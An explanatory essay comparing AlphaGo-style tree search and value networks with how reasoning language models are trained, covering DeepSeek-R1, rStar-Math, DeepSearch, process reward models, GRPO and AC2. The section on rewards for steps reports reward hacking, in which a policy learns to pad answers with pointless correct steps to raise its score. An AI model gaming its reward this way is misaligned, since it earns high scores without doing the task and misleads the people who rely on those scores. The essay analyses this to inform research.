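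A result published the same month made tree search look less necessary. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, trained on text written by R1, scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME with a single chain of thought. That is slightly more than rStar-Math achieved with 64 searched solutions, which used about a million tokens per problem at the average above. Voting over the answers from 64 chains raised the R1-trained model's score to 83.3%. The comparison shows that a model of this size could do without tree search once it had learned to write long chains. It doesn't show which training method is better, because the R1-trained model learned from a far stronger teacher.

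### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek had tried to build R1 with a tree. Citing AlphaGo and AlphaZero as its inspiration, the company prompted its model to mark separate reasoning steps with tags, so that a program could treat each step as a move. It then ran a loop like AlphaZero's:

1. MCTS, guided by a value model trained beforehand, looked for answers to a set of questions.
2. DeepSeek trained both the policy and the value model on the questions and the answers found.
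3. The improved models guided the next round of search.

DeepSeek reports two problems with scaling this up. First, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and far exceeds the number of lines of play in chess. DeepSeek therefore limited how far each node could be extended, but the search could then get stuck in a local optimum, a solution better than similar ones but worse than others the search couldn't reach. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its errors lead to poor solutions, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could detect fine differences between steps. Without a value model that kept getting better, the training loop couldn't keep improving the policy as AlphaGo's had.

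Each problem makes the other worse. In a larger space, the search depends more on the value model's estimates, and a poor value model fills the next round's training data with poor solutions.

DeepSeek concluded that MCTS can improve answers when a trained value model guides it, but that using search to improve the model repeatedly is difficult. The company warns that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work, and it gives no scores for the attempt. These early experiments may have failed partly because of the models used. In the project's initial phase, even ordinary reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gains on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, and it succeeded only on larger ones.

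rStar-Math's success is compatible with this. Guan and colleagues kept the loop going for four rounds by accepting only steps with working code and by training their scorer to tell good steps from bad ones rather than predict exact values. They stopped after checking 20 of the unsolved problems by hand and finding that 19 had wrong reference answers, which led them to judge that most of the unsolved problems were faulty. It is unknown whether their loop would have brought a much larger model to R1's level of 79.8% on the AIME with one chain of thought.

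### Why visit counts suit Go better than text

PUCT, AlphaGo's rule for choosing a branch, divides each move's exploration bonus by one plus the number of times the search has visited that move. The bonus works only if the search returns to the same moves. Eric Jang, the robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, told Dwarkesh in May 2026 that with a language model, "you're most likely never going to sample the same child more than once."

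A Go position offers at most 361 points to play on, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. Spread evenly, those simulations would visit each of 361 moves four or five times, but they would reach fewer than 2% of 100,000 tokens. Two moves ahead, there are about 130,000 possible sequences in Go, compared with 10 billion two-token sequences in text.

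This overstates the problem for single tokens, because no sensible search spreads its visits evenly, and a language model often gives nearly all its probability to a handful of tokens, which a search would visit repeatedly. But those visits may achieve little, because many continuations make the same argument in slightly different words. If just two tokens were plausible at each of 100 places, there would be about 10³⁰ possible continuations. Different orders of moves in Go can also lead to the same position, but a program can recognise this because the boards are identical. It can't so easily tell that "so x is even" and "therefore x must be even" mean the same thing. Jang worries that PUCT would be too greedy about individual tokens and produce obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

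If a move is a whole step, his point applies in full. Suppose a step has 50 tokens and the model gave each of them a probability of 80%. The chance of writing exactly the same step again is 0.8 to the power of 50, or about 1 in 70,000. Nearly every sample is therefore a new branch with one visit. Its value comes from a single evaluation, so random errors don't average out as they do over thousands of simulations. AlphaGo's final rule of playing the most visited move also can't pick a branch when they all have the same count.

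Tree search with a language model usually samples a few candidate next steps at each position and then stops adding new ones. The search can then revisit the same candidates many times, which makes their visit counts meaningful. But it can't consider a step that isn't among the candidates, however long it runs. If a crucial step has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, eight samples will include it about 8% of the time, and 32 samples about 28%.

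AlphaGo's search tree had a branch for every legal move. If it had considered only eight moves sampled from its policy, it would have missed Move 37 more than 99.9% of the time, because the policy gave that move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Limiting the number of candidates makes tree search practical for text, but it also removes most of the chance of finding moves to which the policy gives a very low probability.

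Even rStar-Math relied little on visit counts when it answered questions. For each step, it drew 32 candidates but allowed only four rollouts, too few to compare the candidates by their visits. It also chose its final answer by the scoring model's rating.

### A fair test at equal cost

In *DeepSearch* (September 2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues used tree search only during training. The finished model writes one chain of thought, like any other reasoning model. They started from Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B v2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that was improving very slowly after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They thought ordinary training explored too little, because independent attempts at a hard problem tend to repeat the same likely mistakes.

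In DeepSearch, a move is a block of up to 256 tokens, regardless of sentence boundaries. Each node has eight candidate continuations, and a solution can be up to 64 blocks long. A verifier checks the final answers, and the program passes the results back along the path, giving more weight to later blocks. If every attempt fails, the program picks the wrong solution in which the model was most confident and trains the model against it. The search is too slow to use on every problem, so Wu and colleagues used it only on problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time.

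They also changed how the program chooses where to search next. Instead of working down from the root as AlphaGo did, it compares all the unexpanded nodes in the tree directly and extends the one with the highest priority:

priority = 0.4 · tanh(Q of the parent) + 0.01 · √(depth / 64)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so extreme values can't dominate. For a node at depth 16 whose parent has a value of 0.5, the quality term is about 0.185 and the depth term 0.005. The program mostly follows good results and slightly prefers longer solutions when results are similar. Unlike PUCT, this formula has no exploration bonus for rarely visited nodes. The program still uses UCT, but only to compare candidates that share a parent.

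Wu and colleagues also trained the starting model further with ordinary reinforcement learning, which allows a direct comparison at equal compute. The scores are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Processor-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| With the tree, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

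Each training step with the tree took more than six times as long as an ordinary one, but the model learned more from it. For the same processor-hours, training with the tree gained 1.25 points and ordinary training gained 0.08. Almost six times as much ordinary training still didn't close the gap. Among the systems described here, this is the clearest evidence that a tree can be worth the extra computation.

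The gain is still small. It comes from one very small model that had almost stopped improving, and another training run might give a somewhat different figure. DeepSearch also started from a model that had already taken 24,000 processor-hours to train, and improved it further. Wu and colleagues' description of DeepSearch as 72 times more efficient than that earlier training is therefore misleading.

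The first version of DeepSearch, which added MCTS with a plain rule for passing results back to earlier steps, scored 60.27%, lower than the model it started from. The score passed the starting model's only after Wu and colleagues changed that rule and gave each step its own credit. The new way of choosing nodes then added 0.63 points. Tree search over text seems to need its own rules, which fits Jang's argument.

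DeepSearch also shows that tree search can help train a model that doesn't use it when answering. A reader of Lambert's post had suggested that OpenAI trained o1 this way, but DeepSearch isn't evidence that it did.

### Whether forward search will return

Dwarkesh asked Jang whether language models already learn to do MCTS by themselves when they try an approach, give it up and go back. Jang agreed that they manage something like human reasoning without an explicit tree. He still thinks that looking ahead along several lines to see which are valuable might return, though perhaps not in AlphaGo's form. He expects it to suit mathematics, where a solver can often go back and see which paths look good, better than business negotiation, which is less like a tree. AlphaProof searches for proofs in a formal language, where a computer can check each step.

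Newer systems search over different units. *MARVEL* (2026) describes an assistant for technical research questions that looks up documents before it answers. If its first lookup misses an important document, the later steps have to work without it. For difficult questions, it therefore uses MCTS over sub-questions, spending more computation on those that look most promising and combining the best evidence into an answer. (The paper calls this feature DeepSearch, but it is unrelated to Wu and colleagues' method of the same name.) A sub-question is a more natural move than a block of 256 tokens, and the program can judge it by the documents it turns up, which come from outside the model.

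*MaxProof*, from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a system for mathematical proofs that moves further from AlphaGo by using a search modelled on evolution. MiniMax trained separate expert models to write proofs, find errors in them and repair them, then merged these abilities into one model, which works on a problem over several rounds. An evolutionary search generally keeps a group of candidates, alters the better ones and selects again. It doesn't need visit counts, so it doesn't matter that a language model rarely writes the same text twice.

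## Judging an unfinished solution

DeepSeek's attempt at tree search failed partly because it couldn't train a good enough value model, the network that judged unfinished solutions. AlphaGo's search depended on such a network because it couldn't follow every line of play to the end. Silver and colleagues note that chess, checkers and Othello programs had already become superhuman by estimating who was winning partway through a game, but that Go had seemed too complex for this.

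### What AlphaGo's value network learned

To train the network, DeepMind needed positions paired with the results of the games they came from. Training on complete human games worked badly because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. The network memorised how particular games ended instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and result, was 0.19 on its training data but 0.37 on new games.

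DeepMind solved this by taking only one position from each game. That required about 30 million games, which it generated by having its strongest policy play against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network had memorised very little.

The network learned to predict the outcome if this policy, rather than a perfect player, played both sides. A value function of this kind always depends on a policy, because a strong player may win from a position that a weak one would lose.

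In Silver and colleagues' comparison, one pass through the network was more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts by AlphaGo's fast policy. It was almost as accurate as rollouts by the strongest policy, which took 15,000 times as much computation.

AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, although the network alone was enough to beat all other Go programs. Jang told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, that rollouts helped most near the end of a game, when even a quick one usually gives a reasonable estimate of who will win. He left them out of his own version, as DeepMind had done after the Lee Sedol match, and it ran much faster.

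### Right steps and promising positions

Researchers have built several kinds of judge for language models, and people often confuse them. A verifier checks whether a finished answer is correct. A value function predicts whether a partial attempt will succeed. A process reward model scores individual steps for correctness.

Their judgments can differ greatly, as in the earlier puzzle of making 24 from 4, 7 and 8. Suppose the model has just written "4 × 7 = 28, which leaves 8". The arithmetic is correct, but no operation turns 28 and 8 into 24.

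| Judge | Verdict at this point |
|---|---|
| Verifier | None, since there is no answer yet |
| Process reward model | The step is right |
| Value function, for a model that never goes back | No chance of success |
| Value function, for a model that backtracks well | Success is still likely |

Conversely, a step can be wrong and the value still high if the model will almost certainly catch the mistake when it checks its work.

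A verifier can also be a trained network, usually called an outcome reward model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines this as a model that takes a problem and a complete response and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct.

### Step labels from people

The best-known process reward model came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems, one step per line. People then labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The training set contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Because labelling was expensive, the researchers mainly showed people wrong solutions that their current reward model had rated highly.

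Researchers tested the process reward model by having it choose among many finished solutions to the same problem. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems held out of training. On more than 200 questions from recent calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

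The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their large process reward model in place of the human labellers and trained the small models on the same solutions with different kinds of label. Step labels still worked better than labels for whole solutions. The researchers deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that step labels help to select a finished solution, but not whether they make good rewards.

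The scoring rule is also a poor fit for today's reasoning models. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps were correct. If ten steps each have a probability of 0.99 and an eleventh has 0.05, the score is about 0.05. A chain of thought that makes a mistake, notices it and recovers would score almost as badly as one that never recovers. The model couldn't learn about recovery from the labels either, because they stopped at the first mistake.

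### Step labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with rollouts, an idea taken from Monte Carlo tree search. A language model finished the solution eight times from the end of each step, and a program compared the final answers with the known one. The share of correct continuations measured the step's potential to lead to the right answer. The paper calls the result a process reward model, but this potential is by definition a value.

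Suppose a proof is half written and a checker accepts five of eight continuations. The estimated chance of success is 5/8, or 0.63, with a standard error of

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 8) = 0.17

The true chance could easily be 0.45 or 0.80. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 94 continuations. Even the rough estimate requires eight complete continuations, or 80,000 tokens if each runs to 10,000, and it covers only one point in one proof. In Go, the value network estimates the chance of winning in a single pass.

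Comparing two steps is even harder. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.17, their difference has a standard error of 0.24, so eight continuations per step are too few to show that one step is slightly better than the other.

*Math-Shepherd* mostly used an even cruder label, which counted a step as good if any of the eight continuations succeeded. If each continuation had only a 10% chance of success, the step would still be labelled good 57% of the time. Shao and colleagues chose this label because it was easier to use in ordinary language-model training.

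Noisy labels needn't ruin a value function, however. AlphaGo's value network trained on the result of one game per position, a noisier label than eight continuations would give, but it averaged over 30 million positions. *Math-Shepherd* needed rollouts only to produce its training data, about 440,000 labelled solutions, and its trained network could then score a step without them.

The benefits were modest. When Shao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using rewards for whole solutions, its accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 28.6% to 31.3%. Rewards for each step raised it to 33.0%. No text in these experiments was longer than 512 tokens, while a modern chain of thought can be 200 times that length.

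A model may be able to learn to judge individual steps without a label for each one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whole solutions and rewards it only for getting the overall verdict right. The model reasons before it gives a verdict, and checking steps carefully tends to lead to correct verdicts, so training also strengthens its checking of individual steps.

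### How training lost its critic

Researchers have also used value functions, which they call critics, to train language models. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic predicts the final reward from the text so far, and changes in its prediction show which parts of the text helped.

In an invented example, the critic gives an attempt a 0.4 chance of success at the start. The estimate rises to 0.6 after the first passage and falls to 0.3 after the second, and the third ends with a correct answer, which earns a reward of 1. The credits for the three passages are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.7, which add up to 0.6, the final reward minus the starting estimate. Assigning credit this way solves the credit assignment problem as long as the critic is accurate.

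The λ (lambda) setting in PPO controls how much it relies on the critic. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) explains the two extremes. At λ = 0, credit for text before the end comes entirely from changes in the critic's estimate, as above. At λ = 1, each token's credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point, so the critic only supplies a baseline.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm without a critic that DeepSeek later used for R1. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. That average still serves as one value estimate, of the model's chance of success given only the question. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that intermediate states get no credit of their own. A decisive idea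 and a page of wasted work in the same successful attempt therefore earn the same credit.

In return, training is simpler and needs less memory. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that removing it frees close to half of a run's memory. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO also avoids having to train a value function from a language model, for which researchers haven't established best practices.

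*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the usual default, but nearly as well with λ at 1, where it relies least on the critic's estimates of unfinished solutions.

DeepSeek's explanation is that the final reward is unusually hard to predict partway through a long chain of thought, because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. Unlike a Go player, who can't put a captured stone back on the board, a reasoning model can withdraw a mistake in one sentence. This makes prediction harder but not impossible, because a critic could also learn how well the model recovers from mistakes.

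### Rewards for steps and how models exploit them

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's additional reasons for rejecting process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or tell whether an intermediate one is correct. DeepSeek also found that using a trained model to reward steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to get high scores without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have complicated the process.

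Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 for every correct step and 1 for a correct answer. The policy could increase its reward by adding correct but pointless steps, such as restating an equation 20 times. Credits based on changes in estimated value don't have this flaw if the attempt runs to the end, because they always add up to the final reward minus the starting estimate, however many steps there are.

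Better labels wouldn't entirely prevent reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process reward models learn from imperfect data, and that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors. These models may also work poorly on unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites earlier findings that they typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

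The same scoring model can be useful for guiding a search but harmful as a training reward. In *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish scores that guide a search for one answer from scores that permanently change a model through training. A misleading score in a search can spoil the answer to one question, but in training it changes the weights, and the policy then produces more of the outputs that were wrongly scored highly. This may be why step scores helped rStar-Math choose among solutions while DeepSeek found them unsuitable as rewards, though rStar-Math also used far smaller models.

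Ordinary code can check steps in place of a fallible judge. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each basic operation has declared input and output types, so a program can test whether a step matches them. Persuasive writing by the policy doesn't affect this check, but a step can pass it without bringing the problem closer to a solution.

### Attempts to bring values back

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is an author of both the AlphaGo paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he told Patel that value functions didn't play a prominent role in current training. A model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades its solution, and until then it learns nothing. He said a value function would "short-circuit the wait until the very end". If an approach looked unpromising after a thousand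 steps, the model could immediately learn not to choose it in similar situations.

When Patel raised DeepSeek's doubts about judging partial solutions, Sutskever replied that they showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He expected value functions to become useful, if they weren't already, but said training could achieve the same without them, only more slowly. The size of that slowdown matters, because AlphaGo could have judged positions without a value function by playing them out with its strongest policy, but this would have taken 15,000 times the computation and left it hardly able to search at all.

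Several groups have tried to restore credit for intermediate steps. According to Wen and colleagues, VinePPO estimates intermediate values with extra continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does for its labels, and therefore must generate a great many tokens. VAPO and several methods from 2026 train a critic again, but they all still need the final reward of every attempt. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, has a trained verifier that extends automatic checking to problems without a single answer to match, but it grades written proofs and doesn't predict whether half a proof will succeed.

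Wen and colleagues went further in September 2026 with a method called AC2, which often updates the policy without finishing the attempt. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on olympiad proofs as follows:

1. The program cuts an earlier attempt at a random point, and the model continues it 16 times, for up to 10,000 tokens each.
2. A critic scores the 16 texts, most of them still unfinished. The critic is the same language model, prompted to give a number from 0 to 1.
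3. An update makes the continuations with above-average scores more probable and the others less so.

The program does this only for problems on which the critic's recent predictions have been accurate and the model has found at least one correct proof. The critic receives that proof when it scores new attempts. On other problems, the model finishes its proofs, and a separate language model grades them.

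GRPO's best score on a set of 60 olympiad problems was 18.5%. AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and later reached 20.6%. This is good evidence that a critic can do more than supply a baseline, though it comes from one small model and one type of task.

The method worked only under strict conditions. When Wen and colleagues let a variant of it use the critic on every problem as soon as the critic's average error was low enough, the model's score stalled and then fell. With continuations of 2,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the score stopped improving after about 50 training steps, peaked at 16.6% and later dropped to 13.6%. AlphaGo's network could judge the board after every move, whereas this critic needed thousands of tokens between judgements and was more accurate when it had access to a correct solution.

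The critic's individual estimates were still rough. At one stage of training, its prediction at the cut differed from the average final score of 16 continuations by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. An estimate from eight continuations, as in the worked example, would be off by about 0.13 on average. The critic needs much less computation because it reads the text once and outputs a number, but it isn't yet as reliable as sampling continuations.

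### Whether the model already knows how it is doing

When a reasoning model drops a line of thought as unpromising, it seems to have estimated that line's chance of success. This suggests that the model has an implicit value function, meaning that its ordinary weights produce such estimates without a separate value network. Patel asked Sutskever whether training on text might already create such a function. Sutskever thought it could, but didn't find it obvious.

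AC2 offers some support. Its critic and policy share all their weights, and after seven training steps the critic's average error was low enough for Wen and colleagues to start relying on it for some problems. Such fast learning suggests the model already had much of the necessary information. Wen and colleagues also cite POISE, a 2026 method that estimates value from the internal states of the model that writes the solutions. But a critic with special training doesn't show how well an ordinary reasoning model judges its own progress.

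Giving up on an approach is only weak evidence that a model can judge which approaches will work. When the model in the puzzle drops 15 and 4 without trying them, it may be judging their value, or it may be imitating phrases common in human texts, such as "that doesn't look promising", without a good sense of when they apply. Researchers could test this by making the model continue the lines it had dropped, many times each, and comparing their success rate with that of the lines it kept. If the rates were about equal, the model's reasons for giving up would not help predict which lines fail.

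Reported confidence requires a similar test. Among the unfinished solutions to which a model gives a 70% chance, about 70% should succeed. The reported chances should also be higher for attempts that go on to succeed, because a model that solves 60% of its problems could report 60% every time and be right on average without being able to tell a promising start from a hopeless one. A model that reports its confidence only after it has answered is acting as a verifier.

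Such judgements probably vary with the task, as GPT-4's ratings did between number puzzles and crosswords. Even a sound judgement may have little effect on the decision if models give it as little weight as they gave later positions in four-in-a-row.

AlphaGo included every value estimate in the averages it used to choose its next move. A language model's implicit value estimate can influence only what the model writes next, and basic GRPO doesn't use it to assign credit.

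## How each system learns from its own attempts

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves. After AlphaZero plays a game against itself, it has a separate training target for every position, because it ran a search at each one. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens and then be told only whether its final answer was right, and basic GRPO applies that single result to every token.

### A better move for every position

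In each position of a training game, AlphaZero runs its tree search and counts how often the simulations chose each move. The shares of these visits form a probability distribution, written π. AlphaZero chooses its move according to π, plays both sides of the game to the end in this way, and records the result z as +1, 0 or −1. It then trains its network on the positions. For each one, the network outputs its own move probabilities p and its own estimate v of the result, and training reduces an error measure called the loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* gives it as

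loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is a sum over all legal moves a, and it is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The last term penalises large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training positions, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

In an invented position with three legal moves, a search of 1,600 simulations might change the network's preferences like this:

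| Move | Network's probability (p) | Visits in the search | Target (π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 160 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,280 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 160 | 0.1 |

The second term of the loss is 1.19 here and would fall to 0.64 if the network learned to match the search's probabilities exactly. Suppose the network also estimated the position at +0.2 and the player went on to lose. The first term is then (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and training lowers the value estimate. The network still learns to prefer move B, even though the player who chose it lost, because the target for the moves comes from the search and not from the result. As Jang told Dwarkesh, the tree search looks for a better move in each position than the network's first guess, rather than working out which moves won the game.

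In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a stronger one. Once the network has learned to imitate the stronger policy, the next search starts from better guesses about which moves to play, so it finds better moves with the same number of simulations.

The search is not guaranteed to improve on the network. Jang calls the improvement a heuristic that works in practice, but warns that if programs always resign lost games early, the value network may become less accurate for positions near the end. Its errors then spread up the tree, and the search can produce worse moves than the network would have chosen alone. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its training games without resigning. DeepMind did this to check how many of the games it would have resigned were winnable, but Jang suggests the same practice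 for keeping the value network accurate. DeepMind also tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used the new network to generate training games only if it won more than 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test, updated a single network continually and still improved.

Targets of this quality take a lot of computation to produce. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and only 64, of a newer generation, to train the network on them. But the targets stay useful for some time. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games, many of which weaker versions had played. A target records what to play in a position, which is useful whichever version reached that position, as long as the current network might reach it too.

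### One verdict for every token

GRPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question by calculating an advantage, a number that is positive if the answer did better than the group and negative if it did worse. If r is the verifier's reward of 1 or 0, the formula is

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model gives eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these values depend on how a program computes the standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, the advantages are +1.62 and −0.54.

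Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Multiplying the sum by an advantage of 1.73 therefore multiplies each term by 1.73. Jang describes this as treating the entire answer as one action.

The size of the advantages depends on how hard the question is for the model.

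| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on training. When all eight answers get the same verdict, the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes dividing by the standard deviation as a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

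Another side effect of the original formula is that a failing model gets a milder correction per token if it writes more. The formula divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalised by 0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens by a tenth of that. According to *OR Else*, work on a variant called Dr. GRPO identified a bias in the method that can favour longer answers. *PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most software for this kind of training now weights all the tokens in a group equally, and describes this as fairer to long chains of thought. Where researchers used the original formula, the division by length may explain some of the growth in answer length during training, which they have often taken as a sign that a model is learning to think harder.

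GRPO also can't reuse old attempts as freely as AlphaGo Zero reused old positions. An advantage compares an answer with others from the same version of the model, and after many updates the model would write different answers. GRPO corrects for small differences by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it limits how much a single update can gain from changing that ratio, but it still soon needs new attempts.

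### One good move among 30,000

Jang uses an example from Go to show how little a program can learn from final results. Two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49. He supposes that it got the extra win because it happened to play one move that was better than its usual choice. Training then makes the moves from the won games more probable. But only one of the 30,000 moves in the match contains something new, and imitating the others teaches the program to play as it already does.

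Winning 51 games out of 100 doesn't show that the winner played better, so there may have been nothing to learn from the result. If two players are equal, each has a 46% chance of winning at least 51 games. For this reason, DeepMind set a much stricter requirement of more than 55% of 400 games. A tree search over the same 100 games would have produced 30,000 training targets, including targets for the games the program lost.

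Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this complaint. As Patel recalled in his conversation with Jang, Karpathy compared such training to "sucking supervision through a straw". Patel adds that the problem gets worse as tasks get longer. An agent may work on a piece of software for two days before a test shows whether it succeeded, and that pass or fail result is the only feedback from all that computation.

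According to the summary of his 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy explains why reinforcement learning is terrible "but everything else is much worse". He doesn't conclude that researchers should give it up. AlphaZero's alternative hasn't been easy to reproduce in language models, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train one using tree search.

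### Why the method works anyway

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason from rewards for final answers and format, although the criticism seems to imply that reasoning models could hardly learn at all. Patel told Jang he was stunned that a model can learn to build complicated software from yes-or-no verdicts. Jang says of his own example that useful lessons emerge with millions of games instead of a hundred, as long as the training can cancel out the moves that made no difference.

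GRPO's group average does some of that cancelling. Suppose all eight answers in the earlier example begin with the same sentence. It receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero, so the update makes it neither more nor less likely. The same happens to a step that appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, since its success rate of one in four is the same as the group's. A step that appears in both correct answers and only one wrong one receives +2.89. GRPO can't distinguish the good and bad parts of one answer, but comparing several answers partly makes up for this.

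Updates to shared words cancel exactly only at the start of the answers, where the preceding text is identical. Later, the same words follow different text, so the updates cancel only roughly. Two steps that always occur together receive the same credit, even if only one of them helps. But without subtracting an average, every success would make the shared opening sentence more probable, and the changes that mattered would be harder to pick out.

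Much of the remaining noise averages out over many attempts. Suppose checking the result raises a model's chance of success from 50% to 60%, and the program subtracts an average of 0.5 from each reward of 1 or 0. An answer that includes a check then receives +0.5 or −0.5, with an average of +0.1. After 100 such answers, the total credit for checking should be about +10, with a typical random error of 5. After 10,000 answers, it should be about +1,000, with a typical error of 50. Credit for a useless habit has the same random errors but averages zero, so the two habits become easier to tell apart with every batch.

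This depends on the habit recurring. In Jang's example, more games would not help if the good move never came up again. Language models rarely write the same sentence twice, but checking a result or trying a second approach can help with thousands of different problems. Because the same weights produce all the answers, a model can learn the general habit from them. This may be why the training seems better at teaching useful habits than you would expect from one verdict per answer.

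Finally, the model must sometimes succeed. Patel illustrates this with an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need about 100,000 guesses to produce "blue". Ordinary training on text supplies the word, which gives the model about 16.6 bits of information if it had considered all tokens equally likely. A right-or-wrong verdict gives it at most one bit, and only when it succeeds half the time.

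| Chance that one answer is correct | Information in one verdict | Chance that eight answers include a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 99.6% |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 90% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 bits | 0.08% |

In the last row, more than 99.9% of the groups contain only wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them. With a strong base model, many problems are already in the upper rows when reinforcement learning begins. This is consistent with DeepSeek's early experience, in which the same kind of training brought no meaningful gains on its smaller models.

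AlphaZero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner. Two players who know nothing still win half their games each, so the results are informative from the start. Patel suggested, and Jang agreed, that early training mostly teaches the network to recognise who is winning, and that its choice of moves improves once those judgements are good. A model with random weights that attempted mathematics problems would have no informative results to start from.

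### AlphaGo's stage without a search

One stage of the first AlphaGo's training resembles the way reasoning models are trained today more closely than AlphaZero's training does. After the policy network had learned to imitate human players, DeepMind made a copy and improved it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, picking moves directly from its own probabilities. Silver and colleagues report that this stage used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 graphics processors.

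| | AlphaGo's REINFORCE stage | AlphaZero | GRPO with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Network that imitates human players | Random weights | Language model trained on text |
| Search during the attempts | None | At every move | None |
| Lesson for a move or token | Result of the game, the same for all moves | Search's probabilities for that position | Advantage of the answer, the same for all tokens |
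| Lesson from a failed attempt | Make all its moves less probable | Still prefer the moves the search preferred | Make all its tokens less probable |

The first time DeepMind ran this training stage, it used each game's result unadjusted, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This was reasonable because results between evenly matched players average close to zero. The second time, it subtracted the value network's estimate at each position from the result, so a win from a bad position counted for more than a win from a good one. This brought only a small improvement.

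Even with such a crude signal, training produced a policy that won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy it had started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without using any search, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. The 11% win rate for imitation alone came from an older network, not AlphaGo's own imitation policy, so the difference between 11% and 85% doesn't measure the effect of REINFORCE by itself. The games against AlphaGo's imitation policy measure that effect better, and they show a large gain.

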